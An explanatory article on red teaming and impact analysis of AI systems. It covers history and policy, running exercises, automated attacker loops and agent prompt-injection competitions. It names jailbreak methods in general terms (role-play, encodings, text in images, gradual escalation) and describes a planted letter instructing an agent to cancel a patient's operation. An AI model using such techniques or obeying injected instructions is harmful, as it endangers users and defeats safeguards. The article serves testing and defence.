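# Red teaming and broader impact analysis as a safety requirement for AI systems

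## What are red teaming and broader impact analysis, and what does it mean to require them?

Red teaming is a structured attempt, by people or programs acting as adversaries, to find harmful or unwanted behaviour in an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Broader impact analysis is a structured study of how an AI system's use affects people, institutions and society, including people who never use it. Both began as voluntary practices, but since 2020 a large research conference and the United States government have each adopted a rule requiring one of them.

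A red team testing a chatbot that answers health questions for a chain of clinics would try to make it give dangerous advice. One tester might pose as a nurse and ask for a dose that no nurse should give. Another might spend twenty messages persuading it to agree that a patient can stop taking a heart medicine. The team then reports the failures and the inputs that produced them.

Impact analysts start with the clinics where the chatbot will be used. They ask which patients will put off a visit because the chatbot reassured them, and whether the clinics will cut their phone staff once it is running. They look for people it serves badly, such as patients who write in a language it handles poorly. They also consider people who never use it. If an over-cautious chatbot sends every patient with a headache to the emergency department, everyone else there waits longer. They then report who would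 gain and who would lose, how severe the losses would be, and how likely each outcome is.

Neither practice can replace the other. A chatbot might resist every attack and still do harm through thousands of slightly bad answers to honest questions. It might also improve the health of most users but reveal a lethal dose to anyone who phrases the request cleverly. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), a paper on how people build and use tests for large language models (the kind of model behind chatbots), argues that current red teaming covers narrow slices of risk that are easy to measure, fit a compliance duty or have already caused public controversy. Such testing can easily miss the patient who stops visiting the clinic.

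The two overlap. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, want red teams to start before a system is built, by asking whether the problem needs AI at all and how a system would affect different groups. Impact analysts ask similar questions. In most AI work, though, red teamers look for failures that someone could trigger, while impact analysts estimate the effects of using the system, whether or not anyone attacks it.

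### Where the two practices came from

Majumdar and colleagues trace the "red" in red teaming to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. The modern practice took shape in the United States in the 1960s, when the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran Cold War simulations in which a red team played the Soviet Union. According to a later US military doctrine note, described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Red Teams Needed to Critique Military Operations*, a red team should be separate from the intelligence staff "organizationally, physically, and intellectually", so that the same institutional pressures do not shape both groups' conclusions.

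Red teaming has a separate history in computer security. The CyberWire describes a 1965 meeting in California, perhaps the first cybersecurity conference, where mainframe operators discussed how outsiders might break into the new machines. By the 1980s, according to Majumdar and colleagues, the US National Security Agency was using red teams against classified systems. WTOP's *Red teaming, the Cold War-era tactic now used to test cybersecurity defenses* (2026) reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) now defines a red team as a group authorised to simulate attacks on an organisation's systems.

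Red teaming entered AI policy partly because outsiders had no good way to tell whether AI companies followed the ethics principles that many had published by 2020. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) proposed that developers instead make "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements that evidence and argument can support or undermine. They listed red team exercises as one of several mechanisms, along with third-party audits and rewards for people who report flaws. They wrote that knowing a laboratory has a red team makes its safety claims more trustworthy only to the extent that effective practices exist and the laboratory demonstrably uses them. At the time, few AI developers had expertise in threat modelling, the work of stating who might cause harm, with what skill and resources, and what they would try to do. Brundage and colleagues also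 warned that if every red team worked the same way, all of them could miss the same flaw, leaving everyone feeling safer than they were.

In the same year, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the world's largest AI conferences, introduced a requirement for impact analysis. Its *Call For Papers* (2020) required every author to include a statement of the work's potential broader impact, covering ethical aspects and future consequences for society, good and bad. As Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) point out in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, "broader impacts" was already one of the two merit criteria by which the US National Science Foundation judges grant applications, and universities have review boards that vet research on human subjects. However, grant applicants have little reason to discuss negative impacts,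 and the review boards look at harm to the people in the study. The NeurIPS rule was unusual because it covered almost all papers and required authors to discuss negative impacts. Under the NeurIPS (2026) handbook, authors no longer need a broader impact section but must complete a checklist that includes societal impact.

AI red teaming gained a legal definition in October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The order defined it as a "structured testing effort" to find flaws and weak points in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and with the developers' help. The flaws could be harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour, limitations, or risks from misuse.

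The order's definition allows more methods than the older definitions but covers fewer targets. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *AI Hacking in the White House's Executive Order* observed that security specialists normally use "red teaming" to mean imitating an attacker, whereas the order treats adversarial methods as usual but not essential. A panel of doctors who put ordinary questions to the health chatbot and write down the poor answers could therefore count as a red team under the order, but would not under NIST's security definition. Brundage and colleagues had included flaws in a plan or an organisation, while the order's definition covers only an AI system, so it would seem to exclude how the clinics plan to handle the chatbot's mistakes.

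President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025. The order that followed on 23 January, whose text appears in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, gave officials 180 days to draft an action plan, and its definitions section defines only "artificial intelligence". Biden's wording no longer has legal force, but the working definition that Majumdar and colleagues gave in 2025 follows it almost phrase by phrase.

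### What exactly is under test

People who say "we red-teamed it" may mean an AI model or a whole AI system. Executive Order 14110 distinguished the two in a way that is still useful. It defined an AI model as a component that turns inputs into outputs using computational or statistical techniques, and an AI system as any software, hardware, application or tool that operates wholly or partly using AI. In the clinic example, the model is a language model that the chatbot company licenses from a large developer. The system is that model together with the company's standing instructions to it, a drug database it can search, a filter on its answers, the screen patients see and the button that calls a nurse.

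Test results for a model do not carry over to the system built around it, or vice versa. A model that answers a dosing question correctly may answer it wrongly once the system's database feeds it an outdated leaflet. A model that gives a reckless answer may do no damage in a system whose filter catches it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call it an abstraction error to test one component and draw a conclusion about the whole. Their own unit of analysis is larger than the system, because they also count the developer's hardware, governance and internal use of AI as sources of risk. On this view, a model can do harm before any customer uses it.

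Capabilities and safeguards also need separate tests. A capability test measures what a model can do without restrictions. Testers remove the filter, get around the model's training to refuse, and see whether it can, for example, plan a poisoning that a doctor would overlook. A safeguard test leaves the protections on and measures how hard they are to get past. Executive Order 14110 made the same distinction in its main category, the "dual-use foundation model". A model in this category had to have broad training data, at least tens of billions of parameters and a wide range of uses. It also had to perform well, or be easy to modify so that it would, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. It counted even if its developer shipped it with technical safeguards. That makes sense because the ability remains if the safeguards fail or an operator switches them off.

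The health chatbot shows why a rule needs to specify which kind of test it requires. A model without information about overdoses can't help a parent whose child has swallowed some tablets. The company has to keep the capability and rely on the safeguards, so the results of a capability test will look alarming and a safeguard test will matter more. The maker of a general chatbot with no medical purpose might reasonably prefer a model that lacks the dangerous knowledge.

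### What a requirement has to specify

Anyone who requires red teaming or broader impact analysis has to decide who must do it, when, by what method, and to what standard, as well as who checks the work and what happens if the result is bad. The NeurIPS rule and Executive Order 14110 each left some of these questions open.

It can be hard to decide whom a requirement should bind. The order placed its reporting duty on developers of dual-use foundation models, but lawyers at Covington, in *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023), found it unclear how the government would decide which models qualified. For the clinic chatbot, a requirement could bind at least three parties: the developer of the model, the company that built the chatbot and the clinics that offer it. The developer may never see a patient, and the clinics cannot look inside the model. An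 order can also bind nobody. A US order of June 2026 relies on companies' voluntary cooperation with testing and disclaims any power to create mandatory licensing, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

Whether a finding can still change anything depends on when the review happens. Prunkl and colleagues highlight that NeurIPS authors wrote their statements after completing the research, whereas university review boards see a project before it starts. A single check before launch can come too early, because companies constantly change their systems. The chatbot company, for example, might replace its model after the check. Brundage and colleagues warned in 2026 that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

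The term "red teaming" tells readers very little about the method used. At a workshop recorded in Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red-teaming for Generative AI* (2024), the university's Hoda Heidari described her group's analysis of six industry exercises. Some teams consisted of subject experts, some of people sampled from the community, and some of other language models. Some ran one round and others ran several. The threat models were often as loose as finding "harmful" behaviour, which can lead testers to explore whatever is easiest. Heidari recommends fixing the details in advance, including the version of the model, its guardrails, the threat model and the make-up of the team, and then recording the testers' time, computing power and access.

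She would also set a standard for success beforehand. For the chatbot, it might be that ten testers with medical training, given two weeks, find no way to obtain a lethal dose that works more than once in a thousand tries. Those numbers are debatable, but they make it possible to tell whether a company has failed. By contrast, NeurIPS reviewers had to judge whether a paper "adequately addressed" its broader impact, and few authors could have said in advance what would count as adequate.

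The question of who checks brings in four terms that people often use loosely:

- An evaluation is a systematic measurement of what a system does or can do, or of its effects.
- An audit is an examination of evidence against stated criteria by someone other than those who produced it.
- Assurance is the justified confidence that such work gives to people who must rely on the system.
- Certification is a formal statement by a recognised body that a defined object meets published criteria, for a stated time and scope.

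A chatbot company that runs its own red team and publishes the score is doing an evaluation. The evaluation becomes part of an audit when an outsider checks the test records against a written standard. In a 2026 paper, Brundage and colleagues set out four levels of assurance and judged that the two highest were not yet feasible.

Executive Order 14110 immediately drew the complaint that it set no consequence for a bad test result. Gary Marcus, a neuroscientist and AI entrepreneur, wrote that, as he understood the order, companies only had to share their internal test results, however bad the risks might be. Defense One (2023) quoted him contrasting this with the US Food and Drug Administration's approval process for medicines. NeurIPS could reject a paper over ethical concerns, though not on its impact statement alone, and it did so sparingly. Prunkl and colleagues report that in 2020 the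 organisers sent 13 papers with strong technical reviews and ethical flags to a pool of advisers. The organisers rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the impact section or removed problematic data.

The difference all this makes shows up in two short sentences that a legislator might write:

> The developer must conduct red teaming.
>
> The developer must show that residual risk is acceptable.

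A rule requiring red teaming requires an activity, so the chatbot company complies by holding an exercise and keeping the paperwork, even if the testers broke the chatbot in an hour and nobody fixed it. An inspector can verify this easily. If the company must instead show that residual risk (the risk left after safeguards) is acceptable, it has to defend a conclusion, and it could run a hundred exercises without doing so. It needs a safety case, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes as a structured argument for why a system poses an acceptably low level of risk. Red-team results can be part of that argument but not all of it, because, as the same document notes, red teams sometimes miss vulnerabilities.

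A duty to show that risk is acceptable also makes impact analysis hard to avoid. A red team can report that one attack in fifty produces a dangerous answer, but that figure does not show how many patients would ask such a question, how many would act on the reply, or whether a pharmacist would catch the error. Somebody then has to decide how much of the remaining harm is tolerable, and the clinic's owners may well disagree with the patients the chatbot serves worst.

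## How is a red-teaming exercise carried out?

The choices organisers make before testing begins largely determine what a red-teaming exercise can find. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI works with outside testers. The company chooses testers to match its goals and threat models, decides which version of the model they will get, and gives them instructions and a way to record what they find. It then turns their findings into repeatable tests. A full exercise also includes grading the results, ranking the failures, fixing them and attacking the system again.

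### Choosing the harms and the threat model

Microsoft set up an AI red team in 2018, and by October 2024 it had run more than 80 operations on over 100 products. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) advises red teams to start with the damage a failure could cause and work backwards to how it might happen. A red team testing the clinics' health chatbot would start with a person dying of an overdose, then ask who might get the chatbot to state the dose and how.

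Microsoft's team describes each attack by naming the system, the actor, the methods, the weakness exploited, and the attack's impact. The actor doesn't have to be hostile. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user triggers it by accident than when an attacker extracts it. In one operation, Microsoft's testers posed as users in distress, including some who talked about self-harm, to see how a chatbot would respond.

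According to Ahmad and colleagues, each area of testing should ideally come with questions of the form "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" The chatbot company might name the risk of an overdose to a patient's relative, posed by a patient who has no medical training and only an evening to spend. That answer helps the company decide which testers to hire and how long to give them.

The organisers can shorten the list of attacks by considering what the system can do. Larger models can often read text in encodings such as Base64, which turns data into a string of letters, digits and symbols, so an attacker can hide a request by encoding it. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that trying this on a small model that can't decode the text would probably waste effort.

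A vague threat model is most harmful when testers are short of time. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compared six exercises and found that some testers on a time limit kept attacking the same kind of weakness because it readily produced harmful answers. The pass mark should also be set when the threat model is defined.

### Fixing what the testers attack

The organisers then choose a version of the system and decide which safeguards to leave on. Ahmad and colleagues compare several stages at which OpenAI can give testers access to a model. Before the company adds any safeguards, testers can learn what the model is capable of while there is still time to act on the findings, but the model is hard to use and may not show everything it can do. Once the company has trained the model to refuse some requests, testers can also measure its refusals. When the product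 is nearly finished, they can attack the filters around the model, but the product may still lack the monitoring and account bans that support those filters in real use. After release, testers work with the same system as users, but any flaw they find has already reached the public.

The chatbot company could reasonably pay for two rounds, first a capability test of the licensed model and then a safeguard test of the complete chatbot. If the company updates the model during either round, nobody can tell which version produced a failure or whether a later fix worked.

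A team that tests only the model will miss flaws in the ordinary software around it. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a video-processing AI application that used an outdated component, a familiar type of security flaw that prompting the model would not have uncovered. An attacker could have uploaded a malicious video file and possibly gained access to internal resources. The developers updated the component and cut it off from the network.

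### Choosing the testers

In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues compared in 2024, subject experts generally had far more time than crowds of paid workers or conference visitors. In two cases, expert testing lasted six or seven months before release, while crowd members spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task.

Experts are worth the expense when only an expert could recognise a dangerous answer. OpenAI chooses them to suit the product. For GPT-4, a language model, it gave priority to natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's capacity to act on its own. For DALL-E 3, an image generator, it focused more on misinformation and bias. But the choice of experts also determines which harms are examined. A panel of pharmacists will check the health chatbot's doses closely, but may never notice that it gives worse advice in Vietnamese.

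The best-documented exercise with crowdworkers is an early one by the AI developer Anthropic, described in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022). Anthropic recruited 324 people in the United States, mostly through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They made 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes, some with safety measures and some without. At each turn of a conversation, the worker saw two possible replies and chose the more harmful one, and at the end rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. The researchers used the workers' choices between replies to train a model to score how harmful a reply was, then used it to build safer versions of the assistant.

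Among the models trained with human feedback to be helpful and harmless, larger ones were harder to attack than smaller ones. The other models showed no such trend. Models that generated 16 replies and kept only the least harmful were the hardest to attack, but often because they were evasive. A health chatbot could pass a red-team test in the same way, by telling every patient to ask a doctor.

The exercise also showed how pay and instructions affect what crowdworkers find. Workers on Mechanical Turk earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for every five conversations, so some reused a single sentence pattern and swapped a word or two. About 50 workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks. The dataset of almost 39,000 attempts had obvious gaps. Nobody tried to obtain malicious code, even though the models had trained partly on code, and the dataset included none of the role-play attacks that the researchers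 found in their own informal testing. Ganguli and colleagues also couldn't tell whether workers who asked for instructions on making weapons or drugs knew enough to judge the replies.

Public events bring in people whom the organisers would never have thought to hire. At the hacker conference DEF CON, one of the six cases in the 2024 comparison, each visitor could complete only one task. Online competitions last longer and offer prizes, which attract skilled attackers but also influence which attacks they try. If the prizes go to whoever breaks the most models, participants have a reason to repeat a trick that works. The organisers of one contest in 2025 tried to balance this by rewarding speed and the first success against a model, as well as the total number of models broken.

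A bounty programme pays people for flaws they find, often in products already in use. Bounties are common in computer security, and AI developers have begun to use them for agents. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a three-week public bounty on products that let a model take actions for users. One of its sponsors, the developer Reflection, calls it the largest and most realistic AI red-teaming challenge so far. For the chatbot company, a bounty would work best as a supplement after launch, since it can't protect the first patients who use the product.

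### Setting access, time and instructions

Testers should have roughly the same resources as the attacker in the threat model. If the company is worried about a determined poisoner who has a month, a 40-minute session with the chatbot is far too short. The form of access also affects what testers can find. They can send thousands of messages by connecting their own software to the model, and they can see what patients see by using the same screen. OpenAI has used both kinds of access, along with a special interface that displays several replies side by side.

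In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) showed experimentally that the wording of the instructions has a measurable effect on the results. They rewrote each of the instructions from five real exercises for three types of harm, at three levels of detail, which gave 45 sets. A language model wrote 100 attacks from each set and tried them on five target models, making 22,500 attacks in all. The attacker, its method and the grader stayed the same, so differences in the results could be traced to the instructions.

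In one experiment where all the attackers were language models, attacks succeeded more often when the instructions named either a broad type of harm or one precise harm than when they fell in between. Including examples was associated with higher success rates, and including definitions of harm with lower ones. Human testers might respond differently, but a company could still lower its reported failure rate by rewriting the attackers' instructions without changing the chatbot.

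Organisers also need to plan for the testers' welfare, because the job involves reading disturbing material for hours. Ganguli and colleagues warned their workers beforehand and encouraged them to avoid topics they found too upsetting. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft recommend that testers be able to step away when they need to and have mental health support.

### Automated red teaming

Microsoft's team found that it could no longer test everything by hand as the number of products grew, so it built PyRIT, a free toolkit for running attacks automatically. Automated red teaming usually works as a loop:

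1. A person gives an attacker model a goal, such as getting the health chatbot to reveal a lethal dose.
2. The attacker writes a message and sends it to the target.
3. The target replies.
4. A grader, which is often another language model, scores the reply.
5. The attacker uses the score to make a better attempt, and the loop starts again.

In the simplest version, the attacker uses the score to rewrite its failed message, but is not itself changed. Feffer and colleagues used a method of this kind in their 2026 experiment after single, unrefined attempts did not work. More elaborate systems use several models, with one planning the attack and another improving it. Other developers train the attacker, adjusting its internal settings so that it is more likely to produce messages like the successful ones.

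An attacker trained with a reward for success alone will tend to repeat any trick that works, with small changes, which is the problem Ganguli and colleagues had with their crowdworkers. Designers can counter this by adding a reward for novelty. A simple formula is R = S + wN, where R is the total reward, S is the grader's score for success, N measures how different the attack is from earlier ones, and w sets how much novelty counts. To calculate N, a program can convert each attack into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measure the distance between the lists.

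Suppose S and N both run from 0 to 1, and w is 0.5. A successful copy of an old attack earns 1, while a successful attack with a novelty of 0.8 earns 1.4, so the attacker gains by looking for new weaknesses. However, an equally novel message that fails still earns 0.4, so if w is too high the attacker may learn to write nonsense. Designers can avoid this by giving the novelty bonus only when the attack succeeds, but then the bonus doesn't help the attacker early on, when almost every attack fails.

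Automation makes it easy to repeat attacks, which is useful because a model can give different replies to the same message, so a single attempt gives little evidence of how often a failure will occur. A company can also rerun the same tests each time it changes the product. But someone still has to choose the goals, and the loop can only search for harms that its grader recognises. Bullwinkel and colleagues found model graders adequate for simple jobs such as spotting hate speech, but less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine, where they brought in experts.

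The attacks also have to suit the product. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, use the example of a banking chatbot. If most of the attacks have nothing to do with banking, the overall success rate can be misleading, so they suggest reporting separate rates for relevant and irrelevant attacks. The health chatbot could likewise resist thousands of requests for computer viruses but still fail when someone asks about paracetamol.

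### Attacking, recording and grading

Attackers can, for example, ask the model to play a role, build up to a harmful request over several messages, disguise the request in an encoding or a less common language, or place it inside an image. More technical attackers use the model's internal calculations to find inputs that push it towards a particular answer. These methods take a lot of computing power and usually need full access to the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that basic techniques often worked just as well, and sometimes better. One model that read both text and images usually refused illegal requests in text, but often complied when the same sort of request was written on a picture.

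Testers need to keep the full exchange, because developers will struggle to fix a failure they can't reproduce. OpenAI also asks testers to note the type of harm, how serious it is and how they reached that judgement. Some failures only appear in a large set of results, because any single result could be harmless on its own. When Microsoft's team examined an image generator for gender bias, it requested 50 pictures for each description, such as a secretary talking to a boss, and labelled the people's genders by hand.

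Graders can disagree about whether an attack succeeded. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate the success of 1,000 attacks and compared their ratings with the original attackers'. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, agreement was only 0.32 for the five-point rating and 0.49 when they reduced the ratings to success or failure. They had deliberately left "harmful" undefined, so some disagreement was inevitable. A chatbot company could get more agreement with a concrete rule, such as counting any answer that states a dose above the licensed maximum without a warning as a failure. The 2026 experiment suggests that showing such a definition to the attackers may reduce the number of failures they find, so it may be wise to give the detailed rule only to the graders.

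### Ranking, fixing, retesting and reporting

After grading, the company has to decide which failures matter most. It should rank them by how bad the result would be, how easily someone could cause it and how many people it could affect. Without a ranking, engineers are likely to start with the failures that are most common or easiest to fix. If the chatbot insults people in 200 transcripts and gives a fatal dose in two, engineers should work on the fatal doses first.

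Some findings fit no existing category. While testing GPT-4o, a model that can hold spoken conversations, OpenAI's outside testers found that it sometimes unintentionally imitated the user's voice. Ahmad and colleagues explain that in such cases the company has to decide whether to write a new policy or change what it wants the model to do. OpenAI responded with safeguards and a test that detects when the model departs from its assigned voice.

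The people who find a flaw are often not the people who fix it. At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks, and product teams are responsible for fixing them. This division lets testers concentrate on attacking, but each finding then needs a named owner and a deadline, or it may never be fixed. Somebody also needs the authority to delay the launch. All six exercises in the 2024 comparison by Feffer and colleagues found problematic behaviour, and none led to a decision to withhold the model. The companies may have fixed everything important, but Feffer and colleagues often could not tell from the published reports.

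Testers then have to attack the repaired system, since a fix may fail or create a new weakness. Microsoft went through several rounds of attack and repair with its Phi-3 language models. OpenAI tries to reduce the work of retesting by building automatic tests from its testers' findings. For DALL-E 3, it had GPT-4 produce many prompts similar to ones people had written, then checked whether the system refused or safely rewrote those that broke OpenAI's policy. Such tests will detect old flaws that return, but a system can pass all of them and still be vulnerable to an attack nobody has tried.

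The last step is the report. Feffer and colleagues recommend that it cover at least the resources used, whether the exercise met the goals set beforehand, what the developer did about the findings and what other evaluations the system went through. They found specific examples of harmful behaviour in the public reports for only half of their six cases. Developers have a legitimate reason to withhold some details, because publishing a working attack can help people misuse the model. That reason applies much less to costs, but none of the six reports gave a complete figure.

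### When the target is an agent with tools

An agent is an AI system that can take actions through tools, for example by sending emails, running code or operating a website. If the clinics let their chatbot change appointments and read letters that patients upload, an attacker could hide an instruction in a letter to cancel somebody else's operation, and the chatbot might obey it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, because the harmful instruction reaches the model through material it processes for a user rather than through a direct request.

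When the system being tested is an agent, the user may be the victim instead of the attacker. Organisers have to build a simulated environment, with fake patients and appointments, so that a successful attack hurts nobody. Graders have to check what the agent did as well as what it wrote, because an agent asked to summarise a letter could be tricked into cancelling a patient's operation and still send the user a polite summary.

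Gray Swan, an AI security company, has run large public competitions to test agents, with support from the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on one from spring 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes another from late 2025, in which attackers could use only indirect prompt injection and usually also had to hide the attack from the user.

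| | Spring 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successful attacks | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Success rate | 12.7% of user sessions | 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts, depending on the model |

The success rates in the table can't be compared between the two competitions, because the organisers counted successes per session in the first and per individual attempt in the second. In the first, held in spring 2025, indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct ones in 5.7%, which suggests that an exercise limited to chatting with an agent would miss its weakest point. In the second, held in late 2025, attacks succeeded in 4.8% of attempts against agents using specialised tools, such as those for shopping or healthcare, 3.1% against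 agents operating a computer screen and 2.5% against coding agents.

For most scenarios in the later competition, an attack had to pass two checks. A program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action, and a second judge scored the agent's final reply, mainly on whether it revealed the attack. Checking an action is easier than deciding whether a sentence is harmful, so this grading avoids some of the disagreement among Ganguli's reviewers.

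The attackers could see the earlier conversation and knew the exact action they had to trigger, which a real criminal might have to guess, but they had only one turn to make the attack work. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks, not as an estimate of how often attacks happen in practice. When they tried successful attacks a second time on the same model, many failed.

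Attacks succeeded against even the most resistant model, Claude Opus 4.5, in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards its results. Those same attacks worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, depending on the model. One participant submitted a group of 63 nearly identical attacks that succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. This is a strong argument for opening some exercises to the public, because a company that hired ten good testers might easily have missed this participant.

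### How much do these exercises have in common?

Feffer and colleagues argued in 2024 that activities called "red teaming" shared no common purpose, method or way of reporting. They reviewed six case studies and 104 research papers. In 20 of the papers, people attacked the system by hand, and in 42 they had help from AI. In 14, a search program altered prompts until one caused a failure, and in 28, the researchers targeted a specific part of the system. Most of the papers dealt only with harms that people define differently, such as hate speech. Just 19 dealt only with harms that Feffer and colleagues thought everyone would recognise, such as leaking private data.

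Their main objection was to how companies and governments use the term. They wrote that offering red teaming as the answer to every safety concern "verges on security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without protecting them. They still thought the exercises were worth doing. In every case they studied, red teaming had revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed.

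As a remedy they proposed a list of questions for organisers to answer before, during and after an exercise. Besides the details that Heidari, one of the authors, would fix in advance, it includes the following:

- Before: How much risk is acceptable? What might the team overlook?
- During: What instructions do the testers have? Do their resources match those of a real attacker?
- After: What did the exercise cost? Did it meet its criteria for success? Who will fix the problems, and how will anyone know that the fixes work? Who can read the report, and why is anything missing from it?

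The list sets no standard, so a company could answer every question and still run a poor exercise. But the answers would let outsiders see the poor choices. If the chatbot company wrote that its testers were five of its own engineers with one afternoon each, a clinic manager would know to give the result little weight.

Practices have converged somewhat since then. Published accounts from OpenAI and Microsoft agree on the broad procedure: start with a threat model, combine human and automated attacks, and test again as the product changes. Agent testing has converged further. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Gray Swan had held six rounds of its competition on indirect prompt injection by August 2026, with major developers and government institutes taking part. For that one type of attack, developers can have their models tested on the same scenarios under the same rules.

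Elsewhere, instructions still vary widely. Feffer and colleagues (2026) examined 228 exercises and methods and found differences along 13 dimensions, including length, the expertise expected of testers and the definition of harm. Two exercises that look for the same harm in the same system may have almost entirely different instructions. Some reports mention red teaming without describing the instructions. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points out that people now use the term "red teaming" so broadly that some automated red teaming is hard to distinguish from benchmarking, where every model answers a fixed set of questions.

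The 228 cases may exaggerate the disagreement, since 190 of them are automated methods, and researchers who publish a new method have an incentive to do something different from earlier work. Practice inside companies could be more uniform than the literature. But a clinic choosing between two chatbots has only the published reports, and unless both include their instructions, it can't tell whether the chatbot with fewer failures is safer or had an easier test.

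## How much does a red-teaming result prove?

If a tester gets the health chatbot to state a lethal dose, the exercise has proved that a fault exists, however many other attempts failed. It proves much less if nobody manages it, only that this team found no way to do it with the time and methods it had. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft note that red teaming often serves as an "existence proof". It turns up examples of bad behaviour, including kinds nobody had thought to look for, and that can be worth doing even if nobody counts anything.

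A successful attack is limited evidence too. It shows that one version of the chatbot gave a dangerous answer at least once. It doesn't show how often the attack works or whether a real poisoner would think of it, and the dose in the answer might be wrong. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of government tests of advanced models, warns that how readily a model answers harmful questions may be a poor guide to risk. The answers could be inaccurate or too hard for a novice to use.

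### What a clean result rules out

Simple arithmetic shows how much a clean result proves under ideal conditions. Suppose each try at an attack on the chatbot succeeds with probability p, regardless of the outcomes of the other tries. The probability that n tries all fail is then (1 − p)^n.

The usual convention is to keep any value of p that would produce a clean run at least 5% of the time and reject anything higher. The largest remaining value solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, the 95% upper bound on the success rate after n clean attempts.

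After 300 clean attempts, the true rate could therefore still be as high as 1%. If one of the 300 attempts succeeds, the bound rises only to about 1.6%, but the company now has a fault to fix.

Under this bound, some standards that sound reasonable take a lot of testing to meet. In an earlier example, ten testers spent two weeks looking for any way to obtain a lethal dose that works more than once in a thousand tries. To show that a single attack falls below that rate, they would need about 3,000 attempts without a success. Over ten working days, each tester would have to repeat the same attack 30 times a day. Software can easily automate the repetition, but each new attack needs its own 3,000 or so attempts.

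### Many tries at a small chance

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If an attack works 1% of the time, the probability that it works at least once in 100 independent tries is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. With 392 tries, a number from a published experiment discussed below, the probability is about 98%.

| Clean attempts in the test | Highest success rate still plausible | Chance of at least one success in 100 tries at that rate |
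|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | over 99.9% |
| 300 | about 1% | 63% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | 10% |
| 30,000 | about 0.01% | 1% |

The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes four experts at the UK institute asking a chatbot how to make anthrax. It refused, but after they used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts, it eventually gave a detailed answer. An attack with a 1-in-1,000 chance of working on each try has a 95% chance of working at least once in 3,000 tries.

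Safeguards outside the model can therefore matter as much as the model's own refusals. If the clinics block an account after five suspicious messages, an attacker with a 1% chance per message has about a 5% chance of success before the block. If the attacker can open 20 accounts, the chance rises back to 63%. A test that reports only a success rate per attempt leaves out how many attempts a real attacker would get.

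### Where the sums go wrong

These calculations assume independent attempts, but testers repeat themselves, as Ganguli's crowdworkers did. Suppose the 300 clean attempts on the chatbot are really 30 versions each of ten ideas, and if one version of an idea fails, the others nearly always do too. Then the team has learned about as much as it would from ten attempts, which give an upper bound of about 26%.

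An average can also hide how the risk is spread over requests. Suppose two chatbots are each tested with 100 harmful requests. The first has a 1% chance of answering each request on any given try. The second always answers one request and never answers the other 99. Both have an average attack success rate of 1% per try. If an attacker tries every request 100 times, the first chatbot will probably answer about 63 of them at least once, and the second will still answer only one.

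Chouldechova and colleagues found a real example of this when they tested two of Meta's Llama 2 models with 100 harmful requests. They collected 49 replies to each request under each of 49 settings, some of which made the replies more random than others. The average success rate for a single try stayed at around 20% except under the most random settings. But the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose as the replies became more random, because more requests had a small chance of success on each try instead of almost none.

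The calculations also apply only to attacks like the ones in the sample. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this matters. In July 2026, the team, working for the research non-profit FAR.AI, tested four leading models against jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. They assembled 67 building blocks, such as role-play, encodings and fake earlier messages in which the model had already complied, which can be combined into more than 100 million attacks. The team drew 1,000 of these at random, and an experienced red-teamer wrote another 500 by hand.

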